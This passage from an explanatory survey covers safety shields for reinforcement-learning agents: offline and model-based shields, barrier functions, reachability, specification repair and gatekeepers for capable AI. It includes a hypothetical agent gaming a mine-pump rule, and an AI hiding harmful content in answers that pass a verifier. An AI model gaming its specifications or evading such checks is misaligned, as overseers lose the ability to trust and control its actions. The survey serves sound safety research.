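| RECREG, model-free | 0.894 | 0.912 |
| RECREG, model-based | 0.984 | 0.063 |
| RECREG, exact | 0.997 | 0.995 |

Only the exact mode met the requirement. The model-based mode came close, but its agent rarely got the food, and the mode ran at about a tenth of the speed of the other two because it checks a model at every step. This maze, with 8,124 states, was the hardest test for the learned modes, which met the requirement and earned good rewards in several smaller environments.

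Counting outcomes is impossible when the agent sees only images, so Goodall and Belardinelli combined RECREG with DreamerV3, an algorithm that trains a neural network to predict what will happen next. In the Atari game Seaquest, they required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The violation rate was 86% lower than with DreamerV3 alone, and the score was slightly higher. In this version, the safety guarantee depends on the network's predictions being accurate enough, and nobody has proved that they are.

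### Building a shield from old records

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed set of records. Galesloot and colleagues assume that an earlier policy, the baseline, produced the records, and that the designer knows which states are unsafe and which transitions can occur. From the records they compute intervals and worst-case risks, and the shield permits an action if its risk is below a threshold θ. With 90% confidence, the risk of every permitted action is also below θ in the true environment. As with other thresholds for single decisions, the risks can still add up over a run.

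The shield is added to existing algorithms for improving on a baseline policy. One of these, SPIBB, changes the baseline only where the data contain enough examples. Where an action appears only a few times, the new policy chooses it with the same probability as the baseline. This is cautious only if the baseline was safe. The shield removes the need for that assumption by also deleting risky actions from the baseline and dividing their probability among the permitted ones.

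Galesloot and colleagues ran each of four benchmarks 1,000 times. With small datasets, the shielded algorithms earned more reward than the unshielded algorithms, both on average and in the worst ten runs. The difference was largest in a Pacman maze with two ghosts and 118,000 states, where the worst ten shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. On a slippery frozen lake, shielded policies learned from small datasets avoided the holes but never reached the goal. Unshielded policies also missed the goal, and some of their actions risked falling into a hole.

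These gains come mainly from the shield's list of possible transitions and unsafe states, because the probability estimates are imprecise with so few data. With 1,000 transitions and 90% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality allows any probability from 0 to 1 for an action tried fewer than five times, and the margin is still 22 percentage points after 100 trials. With such wide intervals, often no action can meet θ. The shield then permits the action that comes closest and others of similar risk, and the guarantee no longer applies in that state.

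In some benchmarks, the shielded baseline earned less reward as the dataset grew. The additional data narrowed the intervals, which brought more actions below the fixed threshold θ, including some that the shield had rightly blocked when it had less evidence. A fixed threshold, such as the 0.2 used in three of the benchmarks, becomes more lenient as the intervals narrow.

### What protects the agent while it collects the data?

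Hamel-De le Court and colleagues rely on a simulator or on existing data. Their sampling procedure tries every action in every state, including stepping onto a bomb from the neighbouring cell. Sampling each of the five actions 20,000 times in every cell of the 15 × 15 grid takes 22.5 million steps. At one step per second, a real robot would need 260 days and would step onto bombs many times. Their guarantee of safety during learning applies after this sampling, when the agent learns its policy behind the finished shield. If the samples come from a simulator, the guarantee holds in the real environment only to the extent that the simulator's probabilities match the real ones and the real ones do not change later.

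RECREG's exact mode needs no such data because the designer already has the probabilities. In the other two modes, the agent collects the data by acting, with a shield that is still learning. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge in a proof that the safety check "may be wrong at first". The proof also sets the backup policy's initial risk estimates to zero, so it rates every action as safe until the agent has broken the rule. These modes therefore suit tasks where early violations are acceptable.

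In the offline method, the baseline policy collects the data without a shield. In Galesloot and colleagues' experiments, this policy chose its actions at random half the time in three benchmarks and 95% of the time in the fourth, which simulates a boat above a waterfall. The shield is built from these data, so it can protect the agent that later learns from them but not the policy that collected them. Galesloot and colleagues plan to extend their method to agents that collect data as they learn.

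## Does the method work for continuous physical systems?

All the shields described so far work on a finite list of states, such as the cells of a grid or the levels of a tank. A car's speed, position and braking force can each take infinitely many values, so a computation that goes through the states one by one would never finish. Engineers can instead divide these quantities into finitely many bands or reason directly about the equations of motion.

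### What a grid costs

Suppose a car can brake at 5 m/s² and its controller picks a new action every half second, so full braking reduces the speed by 2.5 m/s per cycle. If the designer divides speed into bands 1 m/s wide, a car between 20 and 21 m/s ends the cycle between 17.5 and 18.5 m/s, a range that overlaps two bands. The abstraction has to be conservative, so the environment may choose the faster band. In the game, the car therefore drops only two bands per cycle, which is equivalent to braking at 4 m/s².

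With bands 3 m/s wide, a car that starts a cycle between 18 and 21 m/s ends it between 15.5 and 18.5 m/s. This range overlaps the starting band, so the environment in the game can keep the car in that band forever, even if the car has good brakes.

Narrower bands reduce this error but increase the number of states. With 100 bands for each quantity, a car's position and speed give 10,000 combinations. A quadrotor flying in a vertical plane has six quantities (two positions, two speeds, its tilt and the rate of tilting), which give 10¹² combinations. The most advanced shielding methods can handle only billions of states.

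The rules also change for continuous systems. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2025) describes signal temporal logic, which extends LTL to real-valued quantities. Its basic statements are inequalities such as "distance ≥ 2 metres", and its operators apply to stretches of time, such as the next 60 seconds. It also measures the margin by which a run keeps or breaks a rule. For example, a robot that must stay at least 2 metres from a wall and comes no closer than 2.5 metres keeps the rule by a margin of 0.5 metres.

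### Proving a braking rule for every speed

Differential dynamic logic can describe a controller and the physics it acts on in one formula, with the physics written as differential equations. Its safety statements usually have the form

Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe

This means that if Init holds at the start, Safe holds in every state the system can reach by running the controller and then the physics, any number of times.

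Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, introduce the logic with a train that must stop before a point e on the track. The same model fits a car approaching a wall. Let x be its position, v its speed, A its acceleration, B its braking rate and T the longest time between two decisions. The controller may always brake, but may accelerate only if

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e

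The terms after x are the distance covered during one cycle of acceleration and the distance needed to stop afterwards. For a car at 20 m/s with A = 2 m/s², B = 5 m/s² and T = 0.5 s:

- In half a second the car travels 20 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5²/2 = 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s.
- Stopping from 21 m/s takes 21²/10 = 44.1 metres.

The car may therefore accelerate only if the wall is at least 54.35 metres away. Braking at once would take 40 metres, so a designer who checked only that distance might permit acceleration at 45 metres. Half a second later, the car would be 34.75 metres from the wall but need 44.1 metres to stop, so it would hit the wall at almost 10 m/s even under full braking.

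The proof uses a loop invariant, a condition that holds at the start, implies safety and survives every cycle. Here it is

x + v²/(2B) ≤ e

The left side is the point where the car would come to rest if it braked now. Since v²/(2B) is never negative, the condition implies x ≤ e. This stopping point does not move while the car brakes. The controller lets the car accelerate only after checking that the stopping point will still lie before e at the end of the cycle. The argument holds for every speed and for all positive values of A, B and T, so it needs no grid. However, someone has to write the model and find the invariant, which can be much harder than in this example. Proof software such as KeYmaera X then checks the steps.

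Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, turned such proofs into shields for learning agents. Their method, justified speculative control, derives two runtime checks from the proved model:

- The **controller monitor** tests whether the proved controller could take a proposed action in the current state. For the car, this is the braking inequality.
- The **model monitor** compares the last movement with the equations. After half a second of full acceleration from 20 m/s, the car should be 10.25 metres further on and moving at 21 m/s.

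While the model monitor returns true, the agent chooses among the actions that pass the controller monitor. If the model monitor returns false, the agent may choose any action, because the proof no longer applies to its environment. Fulton and Platzer prove that the agent stays safe during and after learning if the model monitor never returns false. They also assume that the agent observes the entire state. Real sensors would rarely report exactly 10.25 metres and 21 m/s, so a practical model has to include error margins.

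In a simple simulation of adaptive cruise control, agents found safe policies faster with these checks than without them. Where the model was wrong, rewarding the agent for returning to situations the model described reduced the number of unsafe states. Fulton and Platzer call these results preliminary. Later work by Feng and colleagues lets the proof contain parameters the agent estimates at run time.

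### Control barrier functions

The braking inequality lets the car accelerate fully at 55 metres and makes it brake fully at 54. A control barrier function can make the change gradual. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive wherever the system may be and negative elsewhere. In its simplest form, the controller must always choose an action that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −k × h

for some positive constant k. The value of h may fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative.

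For the car, h can be the distance d to the wall minus the distance needed to stop, d − v²/(2B). Working out dh/dt turns the condition into a limit on the acceleration a:

a ≤ B × (kh/v − 1)

With k = 1 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the limits are:

| Distance to the wall | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 68 m | 28 m | 2 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² |
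| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

If the agent selects an acceleration above the permitted limit, a safety filter can replace it with the closest permitted one. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), a survey and benchmark of methods with hard guarantees, explains that finding this replacement is an optimisation problem that can be solved efficiently when the action enters the equations of motion linearly.

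The guarantee assumes that these equations are correct, or that any error stays within a known bound. It also assumes that h is valid, meaning that every state with h ≥ 0 has a physically possible action that satisfies the inequality. The distance d alone would not be valid for the car, because the brakes cannot instantly change how fast the distance is shrinking. The inequality also has to hold at every instant, so a controller that acts only twice a second needs an extra margin. The terms in T in the braking rule provide this margin.

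Finding a valid h is the hard part, especially when obstacles move. Some methods learn the equations of motion instead of taking them from a designer, but *Disturbance Observer-based Control Barrier Functions with Residual Model Learning* (2024) warns that a filter built on a poor learned model may not keep the system safe. Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding*, combine a learned linear model with a barrier function that looks several steps ahead. They report significantly fewer violations than earlier methods in systems with many dimensions, but this result does not guarantee that there will be none.

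### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes a suitable function, so a designer doesn't have to find one. It solves the same kind of game as a finite shield, but in continuous time. The controller acts to keep the system out of the unsafe region, while a disturbance such as wind or a slope pushes the system toward it. For each state s, the value V(s) is the smallest safety margin that will ever occur if the controller acts optimally against the worst-case disturbance. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) explains that the states with V(s) ≥ 0 form the largest set from which the controller can keep the system safe forever.

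For the car without disturbances, V is d − v²/(2B), the same function as h. If a slope can reduce the braking rate by up to 1 m/s², the worst-case rate is 4 m/s². At 20 m/s, V is then d − 50, so the car has to start braking 50 metres from the wall instead of 40.

A typical filter doesn't change the agent's actions until V is close to zero, then takes the action that keeps V as high as possible. This switch can be abrupt, so newer filters steer the agent gradually as V falls toward zero.

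The guarantee assumes correct dynamics, bounded disturbances and an accurate solution for V. Standard solvers compute V on a grid, which brings back the problem of too many states. Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit at about four state dimensions, fewer than the flat quadrotor's six. Neural networks can approximate V for larger systems, but the proof does not cover their approximation errors. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) uses this approach and adjusted its filter with 157 recorded runs of a real robot.

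Lu, Gosain and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning in the Real World via Adaptive Shielding with Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, tested such a shield on a Turtlebot 2, a small wheeled robot. They started from an approximate model of how the robot moves and made the shield more cautious where the model did not match the robot's behaviour. The robot could then learn with "minimal human intervention". This shows that shielded learning is possible on hardware, but not that nothing went wrong.

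Physical tests are still uncommon. Krasowski and colleagues found 47 papers on provably safe reinforcement learning and listed only six with physical experiments. One of these used an F1TENTH, a small model racing car. Its shield relied on set-based reachability, which uses simple geometric shapes to enclose all the states the car could reach. For most shapes, the computation required grows polynomially with the number of dimensions instead of exponentially, but the method cannot represent every form of safe region.

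### Is there always a permitted action?

A set of rules is realisable if the agent has a permitted action in every situation that can arise. In a finite game, the backward computation ensures this by removing every state that has no permitted action. Rules that engineers write for a continuous system can be unrealisable without anyone noticing. For example, a car 5 metres from a wall at 20 m/s cannot obey the rule "Do not hit the wall in the next half second", because it travels more than 9 metres in that time even under full braking. The braking invariant avoids the problem by keeping the car out of such states.

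Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the rules in an extension of LTL that can compare real numbers. Before the agent acts, they check whether the rules are realisable, meaning that for every possible sensor reading and every history the shield could have stored, some action satisfies all the rules. This is much stronger than requiring that the rules can all hold in at least one case.

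In general, no algorithm is guaranteed to finish this check, because a rule can refer to earlier values without limit. Kim and colleagues restrict the rules to cases where the current state and action determine the next values that matter. For a robot on a line that moves from x to x + a, a statement about its next position becomes a statement about x + a, which the shield already has. The check then always finishes, but the relevant dynamics must be deterministic.

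The experiments used a simulated robot that navigates by lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. Rules that only prevent collisions can leave the robot moving back and forth in front of an obstacle, so another rule forbids it to repeat a recent action in the same place. This rule becomes stricter when it covers more past actions or counts a wider range of actions as the same, and it can then leave the robot with no permitted action. That happened in 336 of 500 test episodes in one configuration. It never happened when another configuration was tested, although the formal check showed that it was possible.

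Using a configuration that passed the check, they compared a trained agent with and without its lidar readings. The shield had access to the lidar in both cases.

| Shield | Trained agent: success | Collisions | Agent without lidar: success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 3% | 22% | 78% |
| Collision rules | 87% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Collision and loop rules | 90% | 0% | 47% | 1% |
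| Both, choosing the closest safe action | 92% | 0% | 69% | 1% |

The remaining collisions came from obstacles that the lidar did not fully detect, and Kim and colleagues note that more beams could prevent them. A realisable rule guarantees that the robot can obey the formula, but the formula covers only what the beams detect. In a second simulation, four agents had to cross a shared space that they could observe completely, and the shield reduced collisions from between 35% and 49% to zero.

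### Masking, replacing or projecting an action

When actions are numbers, a shield has more ways to correct them. Suppose the car is 52 metres from the wall at 20 m/s and can choose any acceleration between −5 and 2 m/s². The braking rule, with the chosen acceleration in place of A, permits anything up to about 0.93. If the agent wants 2, the shield can intervene in one of these ways:

- **Replacement** discards the request and uses another safe action, either a random one or a fallback such as full braking.
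- **Projection** changes the request to the closest safe action, 0.93.
- **Masking** works like a pre-shield and offers the agent only safe actions. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues shrink the agent's whole range to fit inside the safe one.

Their form of masking requires both ranges to have the same centre. For the car, ruling out accelerations above 0.93 m/s² would therefore also rule out braking harder than 3.93 m/s², which the car may soon need. They consider masking easy and effective for a short list of actions, but found no efficient general method for continuous actions.

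The comparison used two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising the flat quadrotor, with five learning algorithms and ten training runs per configuration. No shielded agent broke the safety rule, but the unshielded quadrotor agents did during training. On the quadrotor, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the highest average reward and required intervention least often.

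This result is surprising because projection stays closest to the agent's chosen action. But projection puts the system at the edge of what is safe, which often leaves few safe actions for the next step. Small numerical errors also sometimes left the optimisation problem without a solution, so projection needed a fallback. Krasowski and colleagues recommend it mainly to designers who already have a barrier function or a similar formulation.

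Projection also makes learning harder. In the car, requests for 1, 1.5 and 2 m/s² all become 0.93 and earn the same reward, so the agent cannot learn which request was closest to being safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this "action aliasing". *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) showed that projection can disrupt Q-learning and bias methods that adjust the policy directly, and gave corrections for both. In the benchmark, a simple penalty for each intervention worked best with both projection and replacement. Agents trained this way earned more reward than the average unshielded agent.

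### Checking the neural network itself

A shield that checks every action uses computing time even when the agent behaves well. An alternative is to check the trained network before use. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) tests a network against the controller monitor from a proved model. The software searches for a state that satisfies the invariant but in which the network chooses a forbidden action. If no such state exists, the network can run without a monitor, according to *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025).

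Most networks will probably fail such a test on some inputs. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 agents to steer past obstacles in a simple simulation called Particle World and selected the best five. None collided in 100 random trials, but the verifier found inputs that led to unsafe actions in all five.

They therefore keep the shield but switch it on only where the network might fail:

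1. A sampling algorithm divides the possible inputs into regions that appear safe and regions where it has found a violation.
2. A verifier tries to prove the apparently safe regions safe. Any region with a counterexample joins the unsafe ones.
3. A clustering algorithm merges the unsafe regions, of which there were about 60,000 on average in Particle World. The merged regions may include some safe inputs, which costs time but not safety.
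4. While the agent runs, the software checks whether the current input lies in an unsafe region and calls the shield only if it does.

Corsi and colleagues also tried to compress the regions into a single logical formula, but left this step out of the final tests because it made the agent slightly slower. The table gives ranges over five agents for each task. Running times are multiples of the time without a shield.

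| | Particle World | Robot navigation with local sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Running time, shield always on | 31 to 40 times | 4.4 to 4.8 times |
| Running time, shield on only where needed | 13 to 22 times | 1.5 to 3.6 times |
| Share of steps with the shield on | 29% to 45% | 1% to 62% |

Verifying each Particle World agent took about two hours on a computing cluster. For the navigation task, Corsi and colleagues skipped verification to save time and relied on the sampling step, so the safety guarantee for its unshielded regions is only probabilistic. The method still needs a model of the dynamics to build the shield, and its proof applies only to the network that was verified. If the agent keeps learning, engineers have to repeat the verification or leave the shield on everywhere.

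## Which violations do logical constraints prevent, and which do they miss?

Engineers write a formula to prevent some harm, and a shield or a verified network satisfies that formula. How well this works depends on the kind of violation.

| Violation | Example | Can a shield prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden state | The drone hits a building | Yes, within the model |
| Forbidden order of events | The valve closes one second after it opened | Yes, within the model |
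| Missed deadline | The parcel is still in the air after 30 minutes | Yes, within the model, if some strategy always meets the deadline |
| Unbounded promise | The drone never arrives, although it always could | Only with an assumption about the agent or the environment |
| Difference between runs | One district always waits longer than another, or a route reveals who ordered medicine | Not by watching a single run |
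| Harm that the specification has no word for | The parcel falls on a pedestrian | No |

The first three rows are safety properties, so the product construction can represent their violations as states to avoid, and the shield blocks every action that could lead to such a state.

Deadlines are the least obvious case, because meeting a deadline requires progress and a shield can only block actions. Suppose the drone has 30 minutes and could reach the target in 12, even in the worst wind the model allows. At first, the shield allows detours. Once the time left equals the worst-case flight time to the target, any detour could make the drone miss the deadline, so the shield blocks every action except those on the fastest route.

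"Within the model" also assumes that the labels are correct.

### What "eventually" needs

When an agent must reach a target but has no deadline, a shield can block mistakes that would make arrival impossible, but there is no last moment at which it has to make the agent go there. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a drone that must not drain its battery on the way. A shield that blocks only such mistakes would let the drone circle forever between a charger and a courtyard, because the drone could still fly to the target at any time.

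One solution is to assume that the agent keeps exploring. An ε-greedy agent, which picks a random action some fixed fraction of the time, eventually tries every permitted action in any state it keeps visiting. If the shield keeps the target reachable, the agent gets there with probability 1, but this may take too long to be useful in practice. The exploring agent in the cliff example makes any particular random move with probability 0.025. If the target is ten such moves away and every other move sends the agent back to the start, reaching the target takes about 10¹⁶ steps on average, or more than 300 million years at one step per second. An agent that stops exploring after training no longer satisfies the assumption.

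Otherwise the shield has to force the agent towards the target, and the designer has to decide when. Any intervention may be premature, since the agent might have reached the target on its own a little later. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* mentions one approach, which assigns penalties to violating the property and to interfering, and weighs one against the other.

A guarantee may also depend on the environment. If a gate on the only route can stay shut forever, no agent can be guaranteed to arrive. The designer has to assume that the gate is open infinitely often, written GF open in LTL.

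### Repairing a specification when an assumption fails

*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) includes such assumptions in the specification itself. GR(1), or Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, is a fragment of LTL whose specifications all have the form "if the environment satisfies these assumptions, the system satisfies these guarantees". The assumptions and guarantees may each include starting conditions, rules for each step, and goals that must be met infinitely often. Constructing a controller from a GR(1) specification takes polynomial time, whereas it can take doubly exponential time for LTL in general.

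Their main example is a pump in a mine. It has to remove high water, but running it in methane risks an explosion. The guarantees are

G(highwater → X pump)

G(methane → X ¬pump)

and there are two assumptions: two steps of pumping in a row bring the water down, and high water and methane never occur together. If they do occur together, the guarantees demand opposite things at the next step, and the shield's behaviour is undefined.

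The repair method, called RepairRL, then works as follows:

1. A monitor detects that an assumption has failed and pauses the agent.
2. A program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumptions until they allow what has just happened.
3. A synthesis tool checks whether the system can still keep its guarantees. If it can, the tool computes a new shield and the agent continues.
4. If it cannot, the tool produces a strategy by which the environment would defeat any controller. The learning program uses this strategy to weaken the guarantees as well.

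For the mine, the repaired specification requires pumping only when there is no methane. Georgescu and colleagues also wanted high water always to be cleared eventually. The synthesis tool rejected this goal because methane could stay forever and keep the pump off. They had to assume that two methane-free steps in a row occur infinitely often, which a designer might easily have overlooked without the check.

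The agents trained in a mine where the original assumptions held and were then tested in one where high water and methane could occur together. "Success" means keeping the repaired guarantees. Rewards are negative, so a figure closer to zero is better.

| Controller | Success in the test | Average reward in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original specification | 0% | −821 |
| Fixed controller, repaired specification | 100% | −1,018 |
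| Deep Q-learning, fixed shield for both guarantees | 0% | −747 |
| Deep Q-learning, repaired shield | 100% | −765 |
| CPO | 1% | −780 |

The learning agent lost little reward with the repaired shield and did much better than a fixed controller with the same rules. In Seaquest, the original shield relied on the assumption that the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step, but during the test, consumption doubled once the oxygen fell to a certain level. The repair dropped some goals of reaching divers at depth but kept the rule that the oxygen must never run out. The submarine never broke this rule in the test, although its average score fell from 225 in training to 59. CPO was equally safe in both settings but scored only 20.

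The repaired shield blocks actions after which a recurring goal could become unachievable, but Georgescu and colleagues state that it does not enforce the goal. It would therefore not stop the drone in the courtyard.

Their soundness theorem also does not limit how much a repair can weaken the guarantees. It states that the new assumptions allow the observed run, that the new guarantees are achievable, and that neither the assumptions nor the guarantees are stricter than before. Deleting every guarantee would meet these conditions, so keeping the changes small depends on the learning program. The formulas also do not determine which guarantee to weaken. A repair that let the pump run in methane whenever the water was high would be just as sound, because the logic does not treat an explosion as worse than a flood.

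### A pump that obeys every rule and still causes the harm

The mine's original rules are meant to keep the pump off while methane is present, but they have a gap even when every assumption holds. The formula G(methane → X ¬pump) forbids pumping only in the step after methane is present, so the pump can still run in the step when methane first appears.

Suppose an agent earns a reward for every step in which the pump runs. The water is low, and gas drifts in and out of the shaft:

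| Step | Methane | Does the rule forbid pumping? | Pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | On |
| 2 | Yes | No, since step 1 had no methane | On |
| 3 | No | Yes, since step 2 had methane | Off |
| 4 | Yes | No, since step 3 had no methane | On |
| 5 | No | Yes, since step 4 had methane | Off |
| 6 | Yes | No, since step 5 had no methane | On |

From step 2 onwards, the pump runs only when there is methane around it. The agent violates no formula, so a shield built from these formulas would not intervene. This is specification gaming, in which an agent satisfies the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose. The agent doesn't need to plan this, since it just pumps whenever the formulas allow it. The rules are even worse if the water is high at step 5, because the other guarantee then requires the agent to pump at step 6.

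This example is hypothetical, and Georgescu and colleagues report nothing like it. Whether the delay matters in a real mine depends on how long a step lasts and how fast gas builds up. An agent with this problem could still have a 100% success rate, because that rate measures only whether the agent satisfied the formulas.

Defenders of formal rules would answer that the gap can be found and closed before anything explodes, and here they are right. An engineer can ask a model checker whether the guarantees imply

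G ¬(methane ∧ pump)

and the software will return a counterexample much like steps 1 and 2. The engineer can then forbid pumping in the same step as methane and change the other guarantee to G(highwater → X(pump ∨ methane)), so that the two no longer conflict. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending a broader use of formal methods, argues that explicit specifications let many people audit the rules. It contrasts them with written principles used to train a language model, whose effect on behaviour is hard to trace. The essay also suggests using narrow AI systems to search for surprising consequences of a specification.

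A neural network trained on a flawed reward offers no comparable way to check the rule itself. But the engineer found the gap by writing down the missing property. A model checker compares formulas, so it cannot detect, for example, that running dry damages the pump if no formula mentions wear.

### Other runs, causes and intentions

A shield that checks one run at a time cannot determine whether a hyperproperty, a property of a set of runs, holds, even when the rule is clear. Suppose a delivery service promises two districts equal waiting times. Whether a 25-minute flight to one district keeps that promise depends on the flights to the other. Secrecy is also a hyperproperty, because a route reveals who ordered medicine only if the drone would have flown differently for another parcel. A limit on the probability of a crash also applies to a set of runs, which is why the drone at the junction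 could not have a shield that was both safe and fully permissive.

The usual remedy is a stricter rule about single runs. Requiring a drone to always fly the same route stops the route from revealing anything, and a 30-minute deadline for everyone limits how unequal the service can be, but both rules also forbid some acceptable behaviour.

Many laws raise a further problem because they restrict what an agent causes, not just which states may occur. Ashton (2020), in *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques*, sorts laws by what a machine would have to represent to obey them. Speed limits are simple because they only forbid states. But the UK's financial regulator forbids trading algorithms to create or contribute to disorderly markets, and a market can become disorderly without the algorithm contributing. A shield that treated "disorderly market" as a forbidden state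 would have to prevent something that other traders control. Applying the law requires asking what would have happened if the algorithm had acted differently.

Intent is even harder to express in a logical constraint. American law prohibits spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them. A spoofer and an honest trader who changes their mind can both produce the trace "place, cancel", so no LTL formula over those two labels can forbid one and allow the other. The designer could forbid cancelling within five seconds, but that would also block an honest trader who cancels quickly, and it would miss a spoofer who waits six seconds. In 2020 Ashton knew of an extension of temporal logic that could express causes, but of none that could express intentions.

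### What should an agent do once it has broken a rule?

A safety formula gives no guidance after a violation. Once the valve rule is violated, its automaton stays in the state Broken whatever happens next, so all continuations count as equally bad. Similarly, if the rule is "never eat a ghost" and Pac-Man has eaten one, the formula is violated whether or not he eats three more.

Deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions, can express more. In 2021 Neufeld and colleagues used it to build a "normative supervisor" for an agent that plays Pac-Man. Eating a frightened ghost earns 200 points, but the supervisor's norms forbid "vegan" Pac-Man from eating any ghost and "vegetarian" Pac-Man from eating the blue one. The supervisor translates the norms and the current state of the game into logic, and a theorem prover checks whether the agent's actions comply. The logic is defeasible, which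 means that its rules describe what normally holds and allow exceptions, as in "birds usually fly".

Norms in this system can also use abstract concepts. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), Pac-Man's only duty is to be benevolent. Other norms classify eating a person as not benevolent and define what counts as a person. In a small maze with one ghost, Pac-Man behaves the same way as under the vegan rule. Abstract concepts let a designer change what the duty covers without rewriting it.

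Plain prohibitions like these do not specify what the agent must do after a violation. That requires contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply only when the agent has failed in another duty or is about to. For example, "If the drone hits something, it must land at once" can be written as an ordinary safety property, G(collision → X landing). But if the designer joins it to "never collide" in a single formula, a collision violates the whole formula whether or not the drone lands, so the shield is no longer required to make it land. The landing rule needs its own shield, or a fallback that performs the landing.

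Some contrary-to-duty rules also produce unwanted duties in standard deontic logic, where anything that follows from a duty is also a duty. One example is "do not hit anyone, but if you are going to hit someone, do it slowly". Under this rule, a car that cannot stop in time would have a duty to hit the person slowly. Hitting someone slowly implies hitting someone, so the car would also have a duty to hit the person.

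*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) tries another encoding, in answer set programming, a form of logic programming. It lists contrary-to-duty obligations among the norms that at least one earlier approach had no clear way to enforce. A weak constraint is a rule that the program may break for a stated penalty, and the solver looks for the solution with the lowest total penalty. Penalties can have priority levels, so that no number of minor breaches outweighs a major one. In the mine, a designer could put "no pumping in methane" on the higher level and "pump when the water is high" on the lower one. If methane is present and the water is high, the solver leaves the pump off. When Pac-Man is trapped between two frightened ghosts and has to eat one, the solver can choose the less serious breach. The paper applied its encoding to the vegan and vegetarian rules, training the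 agent on 250 games and evaluating the supervisor on 1,000, all from the same starting position.

Ashton expects that agents subject to many laws will sometimes have no lawful action left and will need a ranking of the laws. Courts can handle such cases afterwards through the defence of necessity, but an agent's designer has to rank the laws in advance.

### From shields to general AI systems

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed applying this approach to far more capable AI. Their paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describes a family of methods with three components, each of which has a counterpart in a shield:

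| Component | Task | Counterpart in a shield |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicts what would happen as a result of an AI system's output | Safety abstraction |
| Safety specification | States which effects are acceptable | LTL formula |
| Verifier | Proves that the output meets the specification according to the world model, or limits the probability that it does not | The solver of the safety game |

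The AI system would act on the world only through a gatekeeper, which would block any output that comes without a proof. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes this as a way to contain systems too capable for today's safety tests, not to change their goals.

The essay also considers an AI that hides harmful content in an answer that passes the check. To prevent this, the essay proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so it conveys at most one bit of information of its own choosing. Few practical tasks have a single correct answer, and for the others the essay suggests limiting the AI's freedom to choose among solutions.

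The main objection concerns the world model. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that a proof applies to symbols and that nobody can describe the relevant parts of the physical world precisely enough for a proof to cover them. Engineers verified the software of the craft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but not the landing itself. According to an analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions. Checking whether a DNA sequence is harmful would be much harder. In 2022 researchers simulated a single minimal cell for 20 minutes, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

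In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the framework shifts the problem from verifying the AI system to showing that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather analyse specific threats directly, and also objects that networks with billions of parameters are far too large to verify. Their size is a serious problem for methods that check the network itself, but less so for a gatekeeper, which checks only the network's outputs.

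*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be sound without being exact, just as a shield's abstraction may include behavior that cannot really happen. For example, one could guarantee that a virus cannot infect people without simulating a body, by checking every viral protein against every protein on the surface of human cells and rejecting the sequence if any pair could let the virus in. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, a tradeoff the essay accepts.

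This answers the point about simulation, but it replaces the specification "harmless" with a narrower one, "cannot enter a human cell". Dickson had already named another route, in which someone inserts the sequence into human DNA with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and the check on viral proteins would not cover it. This is another example of the sixth row of the table, and nobody in this field has a complete list of the harms.

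To handle errors in the world model, the essay proposes a monitor that compares predictions with observations and switches to a cautious backup controller when they diverge. The gatekeeper then only has to prove that the backup could still take over a step or two later, which is easier than proving safety over a long period. But the proof that the backup can recover also depends on the model, and the monitor can detect an error too late. The method therefore suits well-understood systems that leave time to recover, and the essay gives electrical grids and supply chains as examples. It concedes to critics that the approach is not promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally.

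### The proposal in 2026

The best-funded attempt to build such a system is Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple launched at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its aim was to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

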